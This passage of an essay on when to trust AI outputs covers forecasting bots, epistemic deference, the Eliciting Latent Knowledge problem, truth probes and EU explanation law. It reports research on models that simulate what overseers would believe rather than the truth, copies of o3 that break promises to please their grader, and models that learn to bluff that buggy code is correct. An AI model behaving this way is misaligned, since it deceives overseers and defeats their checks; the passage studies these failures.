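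In *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*, Goldberg tries to avoid relying on the future by appealing to the modal properties of reliably formed beliefs, which concern what could or would have happened in other circumstances. These properties may help explain why the doctor's knowledge is better than a guess. They matter less to someone who has a checked proof, because the theorem is no more doubtful if the search that found the proof could easily have failed.

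Goldman and Olsson's answer is therefore an incomplete account of why knowledge is valuable, but it is right as advice to a user of AI, who cares about the model as well as the answer. By November 2026, a sign error had led OpenAI to retract three of the 722 papers it released in October. None of the three had come with Lean code. Once independent checkers have accepted a proof and people have confirmed what it states, a mathematician has no reason to trust the theorem less because the model found it in a strange way. They may still want to know how the proof works, to understand the theorem, and how the model found it, to decide how far to trust its next paper, which may come without a machine-checked proof.

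## Forecasts: deferring before the answer can be checked

Unlike a machine-checked proof, a forecast can't settle a question on the day it appears. If an AI model gives a 70% chance that a government will fall by June, anyone who wants to act on the forecast has to decide how much to trust it before they can see whether it came true. But they can check how the model's earlier forecasts turned out.

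Credentials are a poor substitute for a track record. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. They couldn't all be right, however good their arguments sounded. Tetlock then collected and scored experts' forecasts, and later identified "superforecasters", people who consistently forecast well.

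### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between professional forecasters and bots, programs that use language models to research and answer questions. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions, on subjects such as petrol prices and elections. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It also picked the ten bots by their results on other questions, so a bot couldn't join the team just by being lucky on these 99.

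Metaculus compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative average means the professionals did better than the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, about the score they would get if they had given 49% to everything that happened and the professionals had given 60%. In spring 2026 the bots averaged −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the summer, about the score for bots giving 59.8% where the professionals gave 60%.

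Results on single questions varied far more than that. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the summer one about 93.5% of the time. So the result gives almost no reason to think the professionals are still better as a team, though it doesn't prove the teams are equal. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places.

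In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) noted that bots held five of the top ten places in August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. The winner in a large field has usually been lucky as well as good, so the team contest is better evidence of how bots and people compare.

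Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* offers another comparison, based on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that forecasts for clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that these superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. This is a fair objection to ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where both teams forecast the same events in the same season.

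### What a good record shows

The share of forecasts that come true is little evidence of skill by itself. The writer Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

A single forecast is hard to judge even once the outcome is known. If a model gives something a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good, because events with a 90% chance fail to happen about one time in ten. Forecasters therefore look at calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and the same holds at other probabilities.

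Calibration isn't enough for a good forecast either. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 30% chance. Another gives 60% to 40 events, of which 24 happen, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 happen. Both are calibrated, but only the second helps anyone tell which events are more likely. On Metaculus's scale, the second forecaster would score about 15 points more per question.

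Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration on unusual questions, much as the invented addition model's 95% overall accuracy hid its 60% accuracy on sums with long carries. If a model gives each of 1,000 events a 90% chance and 900 happen, it is perfectly calibrated overall, even if only 26 of the 50 most unusual events happened.

Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. This is only weak evidence for the model, because if the true chance of each were 3%, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing no disasters. An insurer who relied on the 1% figure could be charging a third of the right price, and would need a much longer record to find out.

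In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander says AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody will see what would have happened if they had won. Questions that nobody can ever settle are an even harder problem, because we can't build up a record of answers to them.

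Knowing how a bot reaches its forecasts can help show where its record will stop being a good guide. Metaculus instructed its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is a sensible heuristic, and in spring 2026 about two thirds of the yes-or-no questions ended in "no". But a bot that relied on it too heavily could build an excellent record in quiet years and then fail badly in a crisis, when people most need forecasts.

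### Replace your reasons or add to them?

Even when the record is good and the question is a normal one, a user with their own opinion still has to decide what to do with that opinion. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses this decision for "artificial epistemic authorities", AI systems that are much better placed than the user to find the truth about some subject. The definition is relative to a person, so it doesn't settle whether an AI can have expertise. The Metaculus bots could be authorities for most people but not for the professionals.

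Zagzebski has argued that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, not be added to them. Philosophers call this view preemptionism. Lange formulates a version for AI, in which the system's output should replace users' own reasons for or against a claim. The main argument for preemptionism is that if an authority has a better track record than you, mixing your own opinion with its answers can only make you less accurate than simply adopting them.

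Lange prefers the alternative, the total evidence view, in which you treat the authority's answer as a strong reason and add it to the reasons you already have.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, you are right 70% of the time, and your errors are independent of the AI's.

- You are both right on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of questions.
- Only the AI is right on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%.
- Only you are right on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%.
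- You are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%.

You and the AI disagree on 34% of the questions, and the AI is right on 79.4% of those (27 out of 34). When you agree, it is right 95.5% of the time (63 out of 66). So you should follow the AI either way, as preemptionists recommend, but your opinion still carries information, because you should be much less confident in the AI's answer when you disagree with it.

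A forecaster who says 79.4% or 95.5% as appropriate will beat one who always says 90% by about 3 points per question on Metaculus's scale, more than the gap between the professionals and the bots in either of the 2026 contests. Knowing which probability applies also helps people decide when to look into a question further before acting.

Whether to defer to the AI can depend on how many people disagree with it. If two people who are each right 70% of the time both disagree with the AI, and all the errors are independent, the AI is still right 62% of the time. If three such people disagree with it, the AI is right only 41% of the time, so it would be a mistake to follow it.

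The track-record argument is still a good warning against adding reasons carelessly. If you tossed a coin to decide whom to follow whenever you disagreed with the AI, your accuracy would fall from 90% to 80%. Someone who overrules the AI whenever they feel strongly may do no better, unless they are more often right when they feel strongly. Preemption is safer for people who can't tell when their own opinion is more reliable than usual.

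### When you and the AI make the same mistakes

The calculation assumed independent errors, but people and AI systems often read the same news, and some people form their opinions by asking an AI. The next table keeps the AI at 90% and you at 70%, and varies only how often you are both wrong about the same question.

| Both wrong | AI right when you disagree | AI right when you agree |
|---|---|---|
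| 3% of questions (independent errors) | 79.4% | 95.5% |
| 6% | 85.7% | 91.7% |
| 7.5% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 100% | 87.5% |

As the errors overlap more, your disagreement becomes less of a reason to doubt the AI. At 7.5%, the AI is equally likely to be right whether or not you agree with it, so preemptionism gives exactly the right advice. In the last row, you make every mistake the AI makes and some others, so the AI is always right when you disagree with it, and your agreement is a slight reason to doubt it.

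So the dispute can't have one answer for every user. Whether you should add your reasons to the AI's answer or drop them depends on whether they contain information that its answer doesn't already reflect. You can't tell that from the two success rates.

The same applies to asking several AI systems. In spring 2026, nine of the ten highest-ranked bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey were using the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, so agreement among their bots was weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasters. Adding weaker forecasters can also make a combined forecast less accurate. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

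Lange worries that specialists who always defer to AI will gradually lose their own skills. Judging by the table, this loss could be hard to notice. A doctor who learns mostly from an AI's diagnoses might still be right 70% of the time but increasingly make the same mistakes as the AI, so the doctor's agreement would no longer be a useful check.

### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange thinks the standard objections to preemptionism are more serious for AI than for human authorities. An authority may have missed something the user knows, and an AI's general success can make users assume it has taken everything into account. Preemption can also trap people in communities that trust bad authorities, and AI systems can select what people see without their noticing. Finally, a doctor who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons they can understand.

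For forecasts, the objection about missing information is the most convincing. The worry about communities depends partly on the claim that AI systems show no hesitation or accessible reasoning. That is no longer generally true, since many models now write out long reasoning full of second thoughts, although that reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. Someone who gives up their reasons for a forecast gets in return a probability from a source with a known record.

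Lange proposes that users defer to an artificial authority unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Domain mismatch:** the question is outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- **Undermined reliability:** there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

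Suppose a bot forecasts how many cars a company will deliver this quarter. A record on yes-or-no questions about elections would be a poor reason to trust it, because of domain mismatch. If it has overestimated deliveries in each of the last six quarters, its reliability is in doubt. If the Metaculus professionals give a very different number, they are a conflicting authority, since the summer results give no good reason to prefer the bots. An employee has novel evidence if they know that a factory closed for two weeks and no newspaper has reported it yet.

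The employee's case also shows a gap in the track-record argument. The employee may be right about such questions only 70% of the time overall, but 95% of the time with inside information of this kind. If they then disagree with a bot that is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the bot is right only 32% of the time. Deferring to the bot because of its higher average success rate would be a mistake here, since the employee is more reliable than usual on this question.

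These conditions make the proposal closer to preemptionism than it first seems. In the example of 90% and 70%, none of them need hold, so you defer under the rule just as a preemptionist would. But on the total evidence view, your disagreement should still lower your confidence to 79.4%. The conditions are therefore more useful for deciding when to stop following an AI than for deciding how confident to be while following it.

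Lange also thinks that few current systems meet the requirements for an artificial authority, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when they have reason not to defer. Forecasting bots in public contests do well on the first two because their forecasts are scored continually. They do worse on the third because someone who has to decide in January can't use a score that arrives in June.

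### The teacher who doesn't believe it

Some people would object that a bot doesn't know or believe anything, so it has no knowledge to pass on. On a common view of testimony, a hearer can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. Lackey has challenged this view with cases in which a hearer learns something from a speaker who doesn't believe or know it.

In the best-known case, Stella is a schoolteacher and a devout creationist. She recognises that the scientific evidence supports evolution and thinks she should teach what the evidence supports rather than her faith. So she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, and therefore doesn't know it, but it seems her pupils can come to know it from her.

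In another case, Millicent has perfect eyesight, but a brain surgeon has falsely told her that it is faulty. She ignores the warning, sees a badger and tells Bradley about it. Like Goldman's Jones, who kept trusting his memories after his parents told him they were false, Millicent has a good reason to give up her belief, so she arguably doesn't know that she saw a badger. Bradley has no such reason, because he has never heard of the warning. Lackey concludes that he can know there was a badger even though Millicent doesn't, because a hearer's knowledge depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable rather than on what the speaker believes or knows.

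If Lackey is right, a model's lack of belief doesn't by itself prevent people from learning from it. A model that repeats a fact about evolution is in much the same position as Stella, because it passes on what scientists already know.

The cases don't cover AI completely, though. Stella means to inform her pupils, and most definitions of testimony require such an intention. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis from Virginia Tech, notes that current AI systems probably lack communicative intentions. It criticises attempts to revise the concept of testimony to suit AI, or to invent new concepts, and recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, as scientists use a model without claiming it is the real thing. That seems enough for practical purposes, because people can then ask the questions they would ask about a human adviser, such as whether the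 record is relevant, without first deciding what the AI intends.

A forecast also differs from what Stella says because it may not come from anyone who knows the answer. When a bot gives a 70% chance that a government will fall, it can't pass on knowledge that the government will fall, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see the event fail to happen in three out of ten such forecasts. The user gets at most a well-founded degree of confidence, and for that the bot's calibration on similar questions matters much more than whether it believes what it writes.

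### Expert or instrument?

Philosophers also disagree about whether the comparison with human advisers is a good one. In 2026, Boisseau argued against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They consider Boisseau's objections unsuccessful and suggest that AI is a new case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

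Forecasting bots fit this suggestion quite well. Users can check a bot's forecasts against outcomes, as they would check a thermometer, whether or not the bot is an expert. They can also tell it about the closed factory and ask whether that changes its forecast, which they can't do with a thermometer. Users who treat a bot only as an instrument may miss the chance to correct it, and those who treat it only as an expert may be too impressed by how well it argues.

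### Reasoning on display

Many AI products show users some of the model's reasoning, a summary of it, or just labels such as "planning" and "evaluating". Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this can encourage people to defer to the model for bad reasons. Text such as "I initially assume X, but upon reconsidering" resembles a person thinking, so it makes the model seem able to take over a difficult judgement.

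Lack and colleagues think users defer to an AI that displays reasoning when they also see it as better informed or more intelligent than they are. The ability to think isn't enough, since everyone has it and nobody would ask just anyone to calculate the dose of a drug. The combination can lead users to assume that a system that does well on one narrow task is competent much more widely.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, but some of the research they cite supports it. In health care, for example, seeing what looks like an explanation may make people trust an AI, even when the explanation is random and unrelated to the output. They also report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check the source. That is weaker evidence of deference, because many of those people may not care enough about the answer to check it.

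Forecasts seem especially prone to this problem. Lack and colleagues point out that people learn how far to trust a washing machine's predicted finishing time by seeing when it finishes. Someone who asks an AI about an election two years away has to decide whether to trust the forecast before the result is known, so a fluent argument on the screen may influence them more than the AI's track record, which they would have to look up.

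Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models to give users reasons for their outputs. This goes too far, because a user with novel evidence needs some way to find out whether the model has already taken it into account. If the reasons given for a forecast of car deliveries never mention the closed factory, that is some evidence that the forecast doesn't include the closure. It isn't conclusive, since the model may have used information it didn't mention. The employee can get better evidence by telling the model about the closure and asking again. If the forecast falls by about two weeks' production, the model probably hadn't counted the closure. If the forecast doesn't change, the model either had already counted the closure or is failing to adjust for it as it should, and the employee should find out which before relying on the number.

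## Two reporters who agree wherever we can check

People can check a bot's forecast of a company's sales by waiting for the actual figures, but waiting doesn't help if everything they can see points to the wrong answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes such a case.

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. For each plan it considers, it predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One plan might stop a burglar, while another might let the burglar take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The two videos would look equally good.

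To predict the second video correctly, the AI's calculations have to represent somewhere that the camera no longer shows the real room. So its developers add a component called the reporter, which has access to those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope it will then answer honestly in the hard cases too.

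This training could produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* puts what the AI has registered about the diamond into words. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases people are right, so the two reporters give the same correct answers. If the burglar's screen fools everyone, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

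### 10,000 correct answers

Suppose a reporter answers 10,000 randomly chosen checkable questions without a mistake. We can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 0.03%, a tenth of the bound for 1,000 correct answers. But this bound applies only to the kind of question we sampled, and we couldn't have included questions on which people would be fooled, because we would have marked the answers wrongly.

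More questions of the same kind wouldn't help. If we began by thinking the two reporters equally likely, we should still think so after 10,000 correct answers or ten million, because either reporter would have given them.

This uncertainty matters when we ask about a hard case. Suppose the diamond is missing in 40% of the cases where the video looks fine but nobody can follow the plan, and the AI always registers correctly whether it is there. If the translator answers "yes", the diamond is certainly there, but if the simulator does, the chance is still 60%, because it would have answered "yes" either way. If we think we are equally likely to have either reporter, the chance after a "yes" is 75%.

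This is the strongest argument that it matters how a model reached its answer. When we can't check for the diamond ourselves, how a reporter produced its "yes" is part of the evidence about whether the diamond is there. A new quiz without commas would expose the comma model's shortcut, but exposing the simulator would take questions whose answers people can't check.

### Which reporter would training produce?

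Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a formal version of this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an AI learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would conclude. The two predictions differ when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

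The theorem concerns training that selects systems only by how well they do on the training cases. If the examiner makes no mistakes on those cases but would make some elsewhere, this training can produce a system that simulates the examiner. If the examiner makes mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern that a system can learn, every fully capable system will simulate the examiner, because copying the mistakes earns more reward.

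But the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is when the examiner makes no mistakes in training, and real training favours some outcomes over others. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, which might make the translator more likely. Christiano and colleagues point out that a simulator needs a model of how people reason, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary from the AI's concepts to ours. However, if the AI represents the world very differently from us, for example as individual atoms, the dictionary entry for "diamond" could be longer than the model of a person. The researchers were more hopeful about penalising slow reporters, since a translator can reuse work the AI has already done, but they found a possible way for that to fail too.

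They reject any method that fails in even one conceivable case. This is a sensible standard for a guarantee, but a method that doesn't meet it may still work in practice.

There is evidence that training can produce something like the simulator. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 without safety training. They tested whether the model did what its developers intended or what it expected its grader (the program that scores its answers) to reward. These usually coincide, so the researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents in which the two differed. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and others learned the reverse.

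The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task. Copies of a version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Someone who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the late version fairly honest. The size of the effect varied between tasks, and the experiment doesn't show what o3 would have done after safety training.

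### Does this prove too much?

Patients can't check most of what a heart surgeon tells them. If a perfect record on questions we can check is no evidence about the ones we can't, it may seem that nobody should trust experts either. It may even seem that nobody should trust anything, because we can always invent a rival explanation for a good record. For example, a thermometer that has always been right might be one that works only until a certain date.

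Nobody has a reason to build the Tuesday thermometer, though. The simulator is a much more serious possibility because people supplied the labels, so a reporter can match them perfectly by predicting what people would conclude.

We usually have more to go on than an expert's track record. Other surgeons can check a surgeon's advice, and some experts' claims can be checked later. In the 1840s, astronomers worked out from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that there must be another planet. Friedl and colleagues recount that Johann Galle found Neptune with a telescope in 1846, about one degree from its calculated position. Even before then, other astronomers could judge the calculations, which relied on the same law of gravity that explained the motions of the known planets.

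Experts can also resemble the simulator. A court adviser who always tells the king what the king already believes will seem wise as long as the king is right. Once we learn how the adviser works, we stop relying on the advice when the king might be wrong. Under this argument, we can trust experts and AI beyond what we can check, but we need some reason besides their scores.

### Partial checks

One such reason could come from questions that are hard for the examiner but easy for the experimenter. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person run the vault and try to fool the people watching. The person knows what happened and can grade the reporter's answers. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer will fail whenever the trick works. But a reporter could simulate an extremely careful observer who considers every trick a person could think of. It would pass this test, then fail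 when the AI found a trick no person could understand.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a similar test with two situations that look identical on camera, but only one contains a real diamond. The human simulator has to answer the same way in both, so a reporter that gets both right must have some other source of information. However, the experimenter has to know how to create such pairs.

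Consistency is another partial check. Suppose two almost identical plans both involve tampering, but it is visible in only one of the videos. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case looks like a simulator. Christiano and colleagues note that a bad reporter might also learn to give consistent answers.

Experts who don't know an answer can sometimes rule out wrong ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a disease but can tell that it isn't a heart condition. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model's answer is wrong, the expert has a one in three chance of ruling it out. So if the experts rule out 5% of the model's answers, about 15% are wrong. This method estimates the model's accuracy without anyone knowing the right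 answers, but it fails if the experts are fooled too.

People can also break a hard question into parts they can check. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), it is unclear whether this works for research tasks that lack clear standards of success.

### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Researchers can't directly measure success on questions nobody can answer, so they use questions whose answers they know and keep those answers out of training.

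*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) reports encouraging results from using consistency. The model labels examples itself, looking for labels that don't contradict one another and that it can each predict from the others. In one test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts was by a man. It got 80% right, the same as when it learned from the true labels, while people got 60%. So a model can learn to do better than its human examiners.

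But labels can be consistent without tracking the intended quality. In a test meant to be impossible, Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. More worryingly, the method might find something that stands out to the model more than truth does, such as what somebody in the prompt believes.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for this. They compared methods that use no labels with one that learns from easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. The methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost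 no more than 5 points when punctuation was added to a solution. When asked to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements more by political leaning than by truth.

No method was reliable on every test, and Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed on real questions whose answers can't be checked. They didn't test methods that retrain the model, and the models they used, with 8 and 70 billion weights, are old by late 2026.

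Another approach is to tell the model how good its examiner is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge users' answers to one-digit additions, and rewarded it for agreeing even with wrong ones. Each prompt stated how easily the examiner could be swayed. When later told that its examiner couldn't be swayed at all, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. Three of the nine training runs showed no such improvement. The test also can't distinguish honesty from simulating a stricter examiner, because a strict examiner makes no mistakes about one-digit sums and so both would lead to the same judgments.

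Rewarding claims that nobody has checked can also make a model less honest. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied models that judge whether a program has a bug. A model can prove there is a bug by giving an input on which the program fails, but no test can prove that a program is correct. Suppose the reward is *b* for answering "correct" and *r* for answering "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability *p*, then on a buggy program the honest answer gets an average reward of *pr*, while falsely answering "correct" gets *b*. The honest answer is better rewarded only if *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the models had a *p* of 0.735, so *r* had to be more than about 1.36 times *b*.

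This comparison predicted the results well. In every setting, including logic puzzles and school maths, no model above the threshold ended up bluffing nearly all the time. Models below it did, unless they got better at the honest task quickly enough. Too large a reward for "buggy" also caused errors. When *pr* was three times *b*, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

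### Reading what the model registers

A model's internal activity might show which reporter we have when its answers can't. Researchers train probes to use this activity to separate true statements from false ones. They usually report a probe's AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

But a probe is also a kind of reporter. If it is trained only on statements that people have labelled correctly, it may detect either the model's representation of what is true or its representation of what people believe.

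Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on statements where a translator and a simulator would disagree in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement, including facts, logic and claims about fiction. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and did well on the other four. The researchers then asked the model science questions, asked them again with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer, and collected the cases in which the model switched to that answer. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on these cases.

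A probe trained on all the kinds together, including the switched answers, did well on all of them. So the model carries a signal that covers these cases, but to find it, the researchers needed examples in which they already knew that the user's preference had changed the answer. The model may not rely on this signal much, because strengthening it made the model's answers slightly worse.

Probes can also fail when questions get harder. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on statements about two cities, but did much worse on claims about how many of five cities are in a given country. A probe trained on counts of two cities scored 0.57 on counts of five, while one trained on counts of five scored 0.82. The harder statements are also longer, which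 may explain part of the drop. The largest model tested had only 9 billion weights.

Probes may work more reliably on larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on plain statements still worked when the statements contained "not". The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B but worked on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. This is some reason for optimism, though adding "not" is a much smaller change than moving to questions that people can't answer.

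A probe is useful only if it reveals more than the answer itself does. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports strong evidence that models have "hidden knowledge", meaning that some internal score ranks answers better than any score based on the model's output. But *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The researchers then tested a task without such clues in the answer options, asking where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a measure based on the model's output. On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe found almost nothing. This is good evidence that probes can sometimes detect more than the output reveals, but the advantage was modest.

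*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) borrows a method from criminal investigation, in which investigators show a suspect a true detail of the crime among plausible false ones. The test gives a model several possible answers and uses its internal activity to identify which one it recognises as correct. It scored between 0.85 and 0.93 on models that were hiding answers in various ways. When the knowledge had been erased from a model, recognition fell to the same level as on questions the model had never been able to answer. For the vault, the possible answers would just be "yes" and "no". But the experiments only covered knowledge that people already had, so it isn't clear whether the test would work on a trick only the AI understood.

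Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before the training that taught their models to bluff, so the training couldn't have influenced it. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had ended up bluffing on logic puzzles. It still ranked the two kinds of puzzle correctly, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.99. But the scores had shifted, so with its original cut-off the probe agreed with the bluff on 55–98% of the puzzles where the bluff was wrong. A few puzzles with known answers would be enough to correct the cut-off, but there would be no known answers for questions that nobody can check.

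## The refused phone contract in Vienna: oversight criteria beyond accuracy

Companies that score people's creditworthiness also can't check some of their answers. If a phone company refuses a customer, it never finds out whether she would have paid her bills.

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The company argued in court that anything more than it had already told her was a trade secret, but it lost in 2019. It had told CK only her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data about her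 "equal weighting". The city of Vienna nevertheless refused to enforce the judgment, because it thought the company had said enough.

CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna noticed that the information she had received, including the score, showed very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation apparently described a different calculation from the one that had counted against her, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school after adding 36 and 59 in another way. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the company had to tell her.

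### What the company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that someone in CK's position can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough.

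The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. To take an invented example, the company might tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. This resembles the test that dispositional accounts of basing suggest. Someone could also check the explanation by entering the longer period and running the assessment again.

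Dun & Bradstreet would have owed CK the same explanation even if its score had correctly predicted that she would miss her payments. According to the Court, the main purpose of the duty to explain is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. Even if the company could prove that its scores correctly predict who will pay 99% of the time, CK wouldn't know whether it had used an old address or counted her age against her, so she wouldn't know what to contest.

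A company could also meet its duty to explain a score when the score is worthless. If it truthfully told CK that it rejects everyone with an odd house number, she would know how it had reached the result, but nobody would have reason to believe that result.

The Court also said that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that the Court doesn't decide the dispute itself, so the Vienna court still had to work out what CK should receive.

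### What the AI Act asks for

The GDPR gives rights to the people whose data a company uses. The EU's 2024 AI Act mostly puts duties on the makers of high-risk AI systems and on the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers. High-risk uses include credit assessment, employment and education, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 13*, deployers must be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and which known or foreseeable circumstances could change that. Where appropriate, they must also state how well it performs for particular groups of people. The maker of the invented addition model couldn't just advertise 95% accuracy if it knew that accuracy fell to 60% for sums with long carries. But the maker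 of the comma model has seen only perfect scores, so it might honestly have no weakness to report.

*Article 14* in the European Commission's text, on human oversight, requires that the people who supervise a system be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. This is sensible, but a supervisor can't tell which outputs to doubt just by being aware of the bias.

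*Article 15* of the European Commission's text requires a system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life and to withstand faults, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and tampering with its training data. If a system keeps learning while in use, its makers must limit the risk that its biased outputs will influence its future inputs.

None of these three articles applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, but makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August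 2030.

The AI Act also includes a right to an explanation. *Article 86* in the European Commission's text lets people ask a deployer what role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, and what the main elements of the decision were. It can apply even if a person made the final decision, whereas CK's right under the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without such explanations. The right has applied since August 2026, according to the general date in Holistic AI's copy of *Article 113*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so for now someone like CK has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

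### Grading the steps or the answer

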